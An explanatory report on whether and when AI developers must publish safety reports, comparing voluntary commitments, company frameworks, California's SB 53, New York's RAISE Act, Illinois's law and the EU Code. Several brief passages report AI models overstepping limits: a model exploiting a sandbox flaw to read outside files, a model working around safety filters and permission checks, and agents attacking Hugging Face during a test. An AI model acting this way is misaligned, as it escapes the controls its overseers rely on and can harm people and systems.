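# Deadlines for AI Safety Reports: Whether Developers Must Publish When They Release a Model

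## What a safety report is and when it can be due

In a safety report, the developer of an AI model describes the tests it ran for dangerous behaviour, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large developers publish such reports for many of their models, usually as a public PDF or web page. For years the developers alone decided whether and when to publish. Some reports came out weeks after the public had started using the model, and some were never published. California and the European Union have since written rules on the subject. People who agree that the reports are useful still disagree about whether the law should set a deadline for them, and what the deadline should be.

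### What a report contains

A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September and more than 200 pages long. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is directly available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

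Much of the card reports dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Anthropic compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand, including two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the handful of world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

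That judgement draws on several kinds of test. Specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with language-model experts to plan a defence against an invented crop disease, and the graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists'. The automated tests included two long virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic intends to retire another automated test, on evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run, because it doubts that good scores mean the designs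 are biologically viable.

Anthropic concluded from this mixture that it should treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities and that the model falls short of CB-2, a judgement it says it holds "with some uncertainty". It did not use a formula to reach that judgement. A safety report contains data and an argument from the data, and readers need to see both. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, argues that the best reports let readers trace how a test result led to a risk classification, and also warns that the company under scrutiny controls the document.

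Outside testing is a partial remedy. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself but also brought in METR, which measures how much work AI systems can do on their own. METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research is low. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but still reported it. Outside testers sometimes disagree with the developer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi points out that in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's own biology tests showed very little progress over the previous model, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.

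The card then describes the safeguards: filters that check conversations in real time, access controls, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also explains its release decision. Because the model is the company's strongest yet at cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the public version and accepts that Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests.

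The experts generally tested an earlier snapshot of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic ran other tests on the final version, and it determines the risk level only once it has a candidate for release. Much of the evidence therefore exists before release day, but some becomes available only shortly before.

### Model cards, system cards and their relatives

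The practice began with a much smaller document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the uses it was unsuited to, how its makers had tested it, and how its accuracy varied between groups of people. The proposal was aimed at systems such as face recognition, where companies had sold products that worked badly for darker-skinned women and the errors came to light only once the products were in use. One of the paper's two worked examples was a smile detector, and the proposal did not cover weapons or cyberattacks. The card was to accompany the release, partly so that buyers could compare models before choosing one.

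A system card covers a model and the filters, usage rules and access restrictions around it. Samadi traces the public use of the term to Meta, which published a prototype card in 2022 explaining how Instagram ranks its feed. Samadi treats OpenAI's card for GPT-4 as a central early example for general-purpose models.

A technical report is a longer paper on how developers built a model or model family and how well it performs. It may also include safety results. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) distinguishes the model card, which gives essential information, from the detailed technical report, which follows once per model family, in this case after general availability.

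A safety framework is a standing policy rather than a report on one model. It sets out which capabilities a company considers dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. A framework can also set a testing schedule that has little to do with release dates. Google sets its alarm thresholds well below the levels it considers dangerous, so that if one model stays below the thresholds, the company can assume that models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the dangerous levels.

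The names of these documents are a poor guide to their contents. Google's "model card" contains material that other companies would put in a system card. Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists model cards, system cards, addenda and updates together, and its entry for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to another model's card. Section headings also vary. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names across the documentation of five leading models and 100 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A rule that required only "a system card" would therefore leave the contents largely undefined, so its drafters have to list them.

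### Why release is not one moment

"Release" sounds like a date, but a model usually reaches people in stages.

The first is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model. This can already carry risk. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that involved no public launch, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Some of OpenAI's safety requirements now cover internal development as well as external deployment.

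The developer may then give a limited group access to the model. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026. Google gave cyber defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon, with wider availability to follow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

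A preview, sometimes labelled "experimental", gives the public access to a model before the company calls it finished. General availability begins when the company calls it finished. Users may find the difference hard to notice, but a report due at general availability can come months later than one due at the preview. Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted a dispute in 2025 over whether a preview counts as a release.

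Developers also update models after release. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives the safety results for that update, is dated 27 October, 24 days later. Requiring a complete new report for every adjustment would be excessive. Google took a middle course with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An experimental version from March had triggered an alert for help with cyberattacks, so when a new preview version followed in May, Google repeated some of the cybersecurity tests and relied on the March results for the other dangerous capabilities. But someone has to decide which changes are big enough to require new reporting, and Mamirov and colleagues complain that even major capability updates rarely lead to new documentation.

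A late report is less useful for a model with open weights, which anyone can download. If the report reveals a problem, a company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters or withdraw the model. A developer that has released the weights can't do either for copies other people already have, and can only warn them about the problem.

### The possible rules, on one calendar

A release-day deadline requires the report to be public by the moment of release. A post-release deadline allows a fixed number of days after it. Periodic reporting requires a report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, on whatever models the company has, regardless of when it releases them. Under confidential submission, the report goes to a government but not to the public. Company discretion means no rule applies. These options can be combined. Anthropic already does this voluntarily by publishing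 a system card with each model release and a separate, regular risk report on all its models. The August 2026 risk report described the position as of 15 July.

A hypothetical timeline illustrates the differences. A company begins using a model internally on day −60, opens a public preview on day 0, and declares the model generally available on day 80. A quarter ends on day 50. The post-release deadline is 30 days, a number chosen only for illustration.

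| Rule | Report due | Public use by then |
|---|---|---|
| Release-day deadline, counting the preview as release | Day 0 | None |
| Release-day deadline, counting general availability as release | Day 80 | 80 days |
| 30 days after release, counting the preview as release | Day 30 | 30 days |
| 30 days after release, counting general availability as release | Day 110 | 110 days |
| Periodic reporting, due on the last day of the quarter | Day 50 | 50 days |
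| Confidential submission, due before the preview | Day 0, to the government only | None, but the public never gets the report |
| Company discretion | No date | Any length of time |

The event that starts the clock can matter more than the number of days allowed. If a 30-day grace period runs from the preview, the report is due on day 30. A release-day deadline has no grace period, but if "release" means general availability, the report is not due until day 80. A company under such a rule could also postpone its report by continuing to call the product a preview.

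Under quarterly reporting, how long the public waits for a report depends largely on when in the quarter the preview happens to open. If it had opened on day 49, the wait would have been one day, but if it had opened on day 51, the wait would have been about three months. A quarterly rule can, however, cover models that nobody outside the company has used. The previous quarter ended around day −41, when staff had been working with this model for 19 days, so a rule that covered internal deployment would have required a first report about six weeks before the preview. Neither kind of release-based deadline requires anything during the 60 days of internal use, although a confidential reporting rule could if its clock started at day −60.

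The table would change if the preview were open only to vetted partners. The public would then first get the model on day 80, and a release-day deadline tied to general availability would no longer leave a gap. The table would also change if the company instead published the weights on day 0, because only a report due by that day could influence the decision to release the model.

### Where the positions divide

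Part of the disagreement is about whether promises to publish are enough. Anthropic's card shows that a company can publish a long report on release day. Mamirov and colleagues think incentives generally work against this, because thorough documentation takes dedicated staff and companies in a hurry to launch often put it second. What companies have done after promising to publish can help answer the question.

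Even if promises fail, a law would not necessarily do better. Legislators would have to define release, say which updates count and list what belongs in the report, and an authority would have to notice missing or empty reports and be willing to act. Existing laws have at least changed companies' paperwork, since Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for California's act and the EU's code of practice. It is harder to tell whether the laws have made reports appear sooner or contain more.

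A fixed deadline stops a report from slipping, but it may also push a company to publish before it has finished testing or checking. The changelog of the Claude Opus 4.6 card shows some of what gets fixed after publication. Anthropic made corrections on 6, 10 and 17 February 2026, and on the 10th it added links to a separate report on sabotage risk, published that day. Most of the listed edits were trivial, such as changing a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. One non-trivial edit changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to one about "all future frontier models", to match the wording of an earlier card. OpenAI also edited a passage on AI self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on launch day, and thezvi read the new wording as less definite about what is coming. Early publication with visible corrections may be acceptable, provided that readers can find out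 what changed.

The last disagreement is about what publication reveals. Mamirov and colleagues note that detailed disclosure can expose training methods, data sources and design choices to competitors, and Mitchell and colleagues said earlier that a model card should not force a company to reveal private information. A precise account of which safeguards failed, and how, could also help attackers as well as researchers. People who think a company can publish its findings without such details have reason to favor editing the report, while those who doubt it have reason to favor sending the full version to a government.

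## What promises and laws say about timing

The first promises that AI companies made about safety reports had no deadline. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the report to be public by the time outsiders can use the model. Several other texts fall between these, and they differ in what a company has to report, who gets to read it, and what happens if the company fails to comply.

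### Joint promises

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House, including one to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases". Each report was to cover the company's safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as the company could responsibly publish them. It was also to cover the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

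The promise applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any already released at the time, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Public release triggered the commitment to publish a report, but the companies set no deadline and accepted no penalty. A company that published its report six months after release would have met the wording of the promise but probably not its purpose, because the companies had also acknowledged that users should understand the capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not say whether a state law would be enough.

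The G7 governments followed in October 2023 with a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should publish transparency reports on all new significant releases and keep the reports up to date. It, too, has no deadline or penalty.

Sixteen companies, including xAI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to assess a model's risks before deploying it. The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The commitments set no deadline for this disclosure and do not require a separate report for each model.

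### The companies' own frameworks

A company could fill this gap in its own safety framework, where it can set any deadline it likes. In their 2025 frameworks, four large developers chose to promise little about timing.

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to publish its test results for "major deployments", along with the scope of the testing and its reasons for deploying. The results would cover each risk category that OpenAI tracks. For models above the "High" threshold, OpenAI would also describe the safeguards. It did not say whether it would publish this information before, during or after deployment.

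The disclosure provisions in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 were mainly about informing governments. The company aimed to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A model that passed its tests would never trigger this disclosure. Google publishes model cards as a separate practice.

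Meta, in its Frontier AI Framework of the same month, planned to continue sharing information through model cards and research papers, but again gave no date. xAI came closest to specifying a time: its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 mentions sharing benchmark results "upon new major releases", but in a list of things that xAI "may publish". None of the four set a deadline in days. Anthropic's framework also calls for risk reports at regular intervals, scheduled separately from model releases.

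Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain to laboratory staff in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. If a company wrote "we will publish a system card within ten days of release" into its framework, that promise would now be legally binding. Companies therefore have a reason to leave such sentences out or hedge them.

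### California's release-day deadline

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. In the act's opening findings, the legislature credited the major developers with making safety frameworks normal practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

The Act covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can bring an older model above the threshold by training it further. The Act requires no report for a model below the threshold, even if its capabilities are dangerous.

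The deadline is the same for every developer of a frontier model. Its transparency report must be on its website "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of any new frontier model, and the same deadline applies when it has substantially modified an older one. The required contents depend on the company's size. Every frontier developer must give basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must add summaries of four things:

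- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its safety framework

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover fairness and bias, which the companies promised the White House they would report on.

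A company can put all of this in a system card or model card instead of a separate document, but the card satisfies the Act only if it contains the listed information.

SB 53 has no grace period for this report, although it allows time for other disclosures. A large developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification. A frontier developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Legislators therefore probably chose not to give extra time for release reports. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that publishes on time and later finds an error has not broken that rule if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

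#### Previews, partners and updates

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes making it available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model.

The definition has no exception for previews and does not mention general availability, so the report in the hypothetical timeline above is due on day 0, not day 80. A company might reply that it released an "experimental" model for evaluation. That argument is plausible for a small test with selected users but weak for a product that anyone can open and use for ordinary work, because evaluation is then hardly the primary purpose.

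It is harder to tell when a report is due for a limited release. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, and Google gave cyber defenders early access to a Gemini model. In both cases the users were third parties. If their main job was to test the model, the report was not yet due. But if they were using it to find security holes in their own systems, the company had deployed the model and owed the report before the general public could try it. The answer could differ between two partners in the same programme. Use by the company's own staff is not deployment, since staff are not a third party.

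The Act requires a new report when a model is "substantially modified", but the legislature did not define that term. Each large developer must instead describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to require a new report, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own test. For example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, and the safety results for that change are dated 24 days later. Had the Act been in force, a same-day report would have been due only if the change was substantial by OpenAI's own test. A developer that wants to publish few reports has an incentive to set a high threshold, although the public could see an unreasonable one in its framework.

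#### Reports on internal use

A second deadline applies to models used inside the company. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The public doesn't see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. They also cover less than a full safety report, since they deal only with this risk.

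According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

#### The penalty

Only the Attorney General can sue, and fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The Act sets no daily fine for lateness, so a report that is a month late draws a larger fine than one a day late only if a court finds the delay more severe.

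The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue must publish the basic facts if it trains a model above the threshold, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on release reports are close to a copy of California's, with the same thresholds, definition of "deploy", report contents and "before, or concurrently with" wording. As in California, a system card is enough to meet the requirement.

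The differences from California's law are minor. A first violation costs up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, so a company that is repeatedly late risks larger fines than in California. A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly needs the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the Act. Developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

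New York can also tighten its rules without passing another law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that the Department of Financial Services has rulemaking power and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The department could use that power to settle some questions the law leaves open, perhaps including which updates need a report.

In 2026, Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as an emerging common model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the release-day deadline. It requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable and slightly widens the exception to its definition of "deploy" to include access given mainly for researching a model.

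It is not entirely clear when the Illinois deadline for release reports begins. The duties to have a safety framework and an annual audit start on 1 January 2028, but the clause on release reports has no start date of its own. Read literally, it applies as soon as the Act takes effect. A large developer could object that it would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. That objection has some merit for the risk summaries but none for the basic facts, which do not depend on a framework. The start date makes little practical difference while California requires the same report from the same companies at the same moment.

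The Act's main addition is a yearly audit. Each large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance. This requirement starts in 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the release-day deadline, so the auditor will have to check whether reports were missing or materially late. California has no similar requirement, so its Attorney General has to find out about missing or late reports some other way.

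An earlier print of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly sets the fines at New York's level, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same print adds a fine of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file a separate disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, but it has no fine that grows with each day a safety report is late.

### The European Union

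The EU's rules have a lower threshold and a different intended reader. The AI Act's safety requirements for the most capable models apply to companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of the American figure, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Companies can show compliance by signing the EU Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among those bound by its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means.

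The European Commission published the Code in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a signatory writes a Model Report describing the model's capabilities, the assessment of its risks, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the EU market. Under the AI Act, placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free public preview can therefore count, though a company that keeps its preview out of the EU has more time to provide the report.

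Unlike the American laws, the Code lets a signatory deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, or about three weeks. The AI Office must consider the company to be acting in good faith, and the company must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the company's justification for releasing the model and any material change the model makes to the wider risks. Officials therefore get the conclusion on time but may have to wait for the evidence. The state laws could have included the same arrangement for public reports.

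Those weeks mainly give a company time to write and check its report, since it should rarely need them for testing. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, and it generally calls for signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators unless the new model is similarly safe or safer than an earlier one.

In addition to the release deadline, the Code requires signatories to update a Model Report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. They should send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

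Signatories have to publish only a summarised version of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish even a summary if a model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. The Code sets no date for the public version, so for a company that operates on both sides of the Atlantic, California's law determines when the public can read about a new model.

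Signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The AI Act itself sets the fines, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

### Federal law and the White House accord

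Congress could end all three state deadlines at once by passing a statute that pre-empts, or overrides, state law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply wherever federal law pre-empts it.

Congress had not done so by the start of December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then tried other approaches, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, sought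 comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation already overrides some state AI laws where they conflict with it.

None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC has told the Commission that the Commission lacks that power too. The administration can still discourage new laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans, and that the bill died there.

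The proposal closest to the subject of release reports is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The two had worked together on an earlier draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosing risks, hiring outside auditors or reporting incidents, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Because of the word "new", it is arguable whether the Act would affect laws already in force.

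On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text was not yet public. Under such a floor, whether a release-day deadline survived would depend on how the federal bill handled timing. If Congress allowed 30 days after release, California's rule would look more protective and should survive. If Congress required more detailed reports but set a later deadline, someone would have to decide whether speed or detail protects people more.

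Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is still unclear what the new Congress will do about AI when it meets in January. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, whose trade association represents technology companies, called for one national standard. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to any three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia plans to bring his bill back.

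On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary "Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported its terms that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms do not include a duty to publish safety reports, so they are weaker on publication than the White House commitments of 2023.

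### The texts side by side

| Text | What is due, and to whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Report on each significant new model, to the public | No date; public release is the trigger | None |
| G7 code, 2023 | Transparency report on each significant release, to the public | No date | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safety framework, to the public | By February 2025 | None |
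| Seoul commitments, 2024 | General transparency about implementation, to the public | No date | None |
| Frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, 2025 versions | Varies, from test results for major deployments to warnings for governments | No number of days | None of their own; California can fine breaches |
| SB 53, California | Transparency report, to the public | Before or at deployment, including substantially modified versions | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
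| SB 53, California | Summary of risks from internal use, to the state in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Same two documents as California | Same deadlines, from 1 January 2027; the state must agree to any schedule other than quarterly | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; large developers only |
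| SB 315, Illinois | Transparency report, to the public | Before or at deployment; no separate start date | $1 million, then $3 million, in an earlier print of the bill; large developers only |
| SB 315, Illinois | Redacted audit report, to the public and the state | Yearly audits from 2028; publication within 30 days of receipt | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Full Model Report, to the AI Office | By placing on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
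| EU Code of Practice | Summary of the Model Report, to the public where necessary | No date | Same |
| White House accord, 2026 | No safety report among the reported terms | No date | None |

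## The case for publishing by release day

California, New York and Illinois all chose release day, the earliest of the available public deadlines. The case for that date comes from people who wanted somewhat different things. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) provided much of the reasoning behind California's law. It was written for a working group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The report recommends that developers publish their safety practices and pre-release test results, but it names no date. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, supplied the date in a later bill, SB 53. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025), he presented SB 53 as a way to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law.

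In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), British lawmakers protested to Google DeepMind about its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for a "specific timeline" for future reports. They also complained that no report had accompanied the model, and their reasons mostly support publishing by release day. A promise to publish within 30 days of release would still satisfy their literal request.

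### Who bears the risk, and from when

A public release immediately exposes people to a model's risks, whether or not the developer has described those risks. These people include users and others who never use the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack that someone carried out with its help.

Suppose a hospital connects a new model to its patient records on release day. Three weeks later, the developer publishes its safety report, and the hospital learns that the model sometimes works around permission checks. The hospital can disconnect the model, but the model has already had three weeks of access to the records. With a report on release day, the hospital could have waited or limited the model's access. More generally, Bommasani and colleagues write that other companies in the supply chain can use information about a model's risks and safeguards to adjust their own precautions. The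 Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group that commented on a draft of their report, says published test results give an early view of effects that may be irreversible once they appear on a large scale.

Bommasani and colleagues also observe that people cannot meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society once it is widely used. Their exposure to its risks seems less fair because they never agreed to it. A report is also less useful to these bystanders, since they can't use it to decide whether to accept the risk. Early publication helps them mainly through people whose job is to protect them, such as security teams that can fix vulnerable software and DNA-synthesis companies that can tighten their checks on orders.

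### What a company will do in order to launch

If the law makes the safety report a condition of launching a model, the company has a strong reason to finish the report, because it wants the customers, revenue and attention that a new model brings. After the launch that reason is gone, and the staff who ran the tests have the next model to test.

The same pressure can affect the testing itself. The Center for Democracy & Technology expects developers to be more reluctant to skip an important test in the rush to release if they must publicly admit it. The timing matters because a manager who finds a gap in the draft report ten days before launch can still postpone the launch and run the test. Three weeks after launch, the manager can only explain the gap or run the test while the public uses the model.

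Companies may object that publishing by release day slows them down. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so publishing it adds comparatively little burden. This is a good answer for test results, which exist by release day if the company tested its model before deciding to release it. It is weaker for the writing and checking, which take time and may suffer under a hard deadline.

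This leverage is also weaker in California than it looks. SB 53 does not force a company that has no report to postpone its launch, and the fine is small relative to a large developer's revenue. The deadline therefore relies less on the fine than on companies' reluctance to break the law publicly.

### Checking a company against its own framework

SB 53 requires each large developer to follow its own safety framework, but the law does not prescribe standards or methods, as *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out. To check whether a developer followed its framework, an outsider has to compare the framework with the report on a particular model.

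For example, a developer's framework might require real-time filters for any model that could significantly help people with basic training to make a known biological weapon. If the report places a new model above that threshold, readers know that the model should have the filters, and outside testers can try to get past them. Without the report, readers can't tell whether the framework requires filters for that model.

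A reader could make that comparison just as well a few weeks after release, but the date matters because companies promise to test a model and judge the results before releasing it. A report published by release day proves that the tests in it came first. If the report comes later, the company may have run some of the tests after the public already had the model.

*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that Google broke the spirit of its Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, because its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared 22 days after the model became publicly available. Google DeepMind maintains that it kept its promises and that the model went through rigorous checks, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Both claims could be true, since a company can test a model before release and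 report on it late. But without a report on release day, outsiders had to take Google's word that the testing came first.

How much outsiders can verify also depends on how detailed the report is. The Center for Democracy & Technology considers a label such as "low" or "medium" risk to be of limited value on its own, and wants enough scientific detail for independent experts to criticise and repeat the tests. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which ran OpenAI's o3-mini model on a mathematics benchmark and got substantially different results from OpenAI's own. SB 53 requires less detail, since a large developer need only summarise its risk assessments and their results. Legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). So readers in California can often use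 a company's own account to check whether it followed its framework, but are less able to check whether that account is accurate. Bommasani and colleagues' "trust but verify" approach relies on outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers, as well as published reports, for verification.

### Why candour may need a common rule

The Center for Democracy & Technology gives two reasons why companies may become less willing to publish voluntarily as models improve, even if publishing is good for public trust. A stronger model can earn more, so each week of delay in releasing it costs more. It may also have more dangerous capabilities, and a company may fear that describing them would hurt its reputation. Companies would then be most tempted to withhold information about the models that the public most needs to know about.

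Competition makes this worse, because a company that publishes alone faces criticism and delays that a silent rival avoids. In an example with invented numbers, companies A and B are about to launch similar models, and each can publish a safety report on release day or stay silent. If both publish, each makes a profit of $100 million from the launch. If both stay silent, each makes $80 million, because cautious customers such as banks and hospitals are reluctant to buy models they cannot assess. If only one publishes, critics concentrate on the risks it has admitted, and its launch slips while it finishes the report. It makes $50 million, while its rival gains some of its customers and makes $120 million.

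| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 50, B earns 120 |
| **A stays silent** | A earns 120, B earns 50 | A earns 80, B earns 80 |

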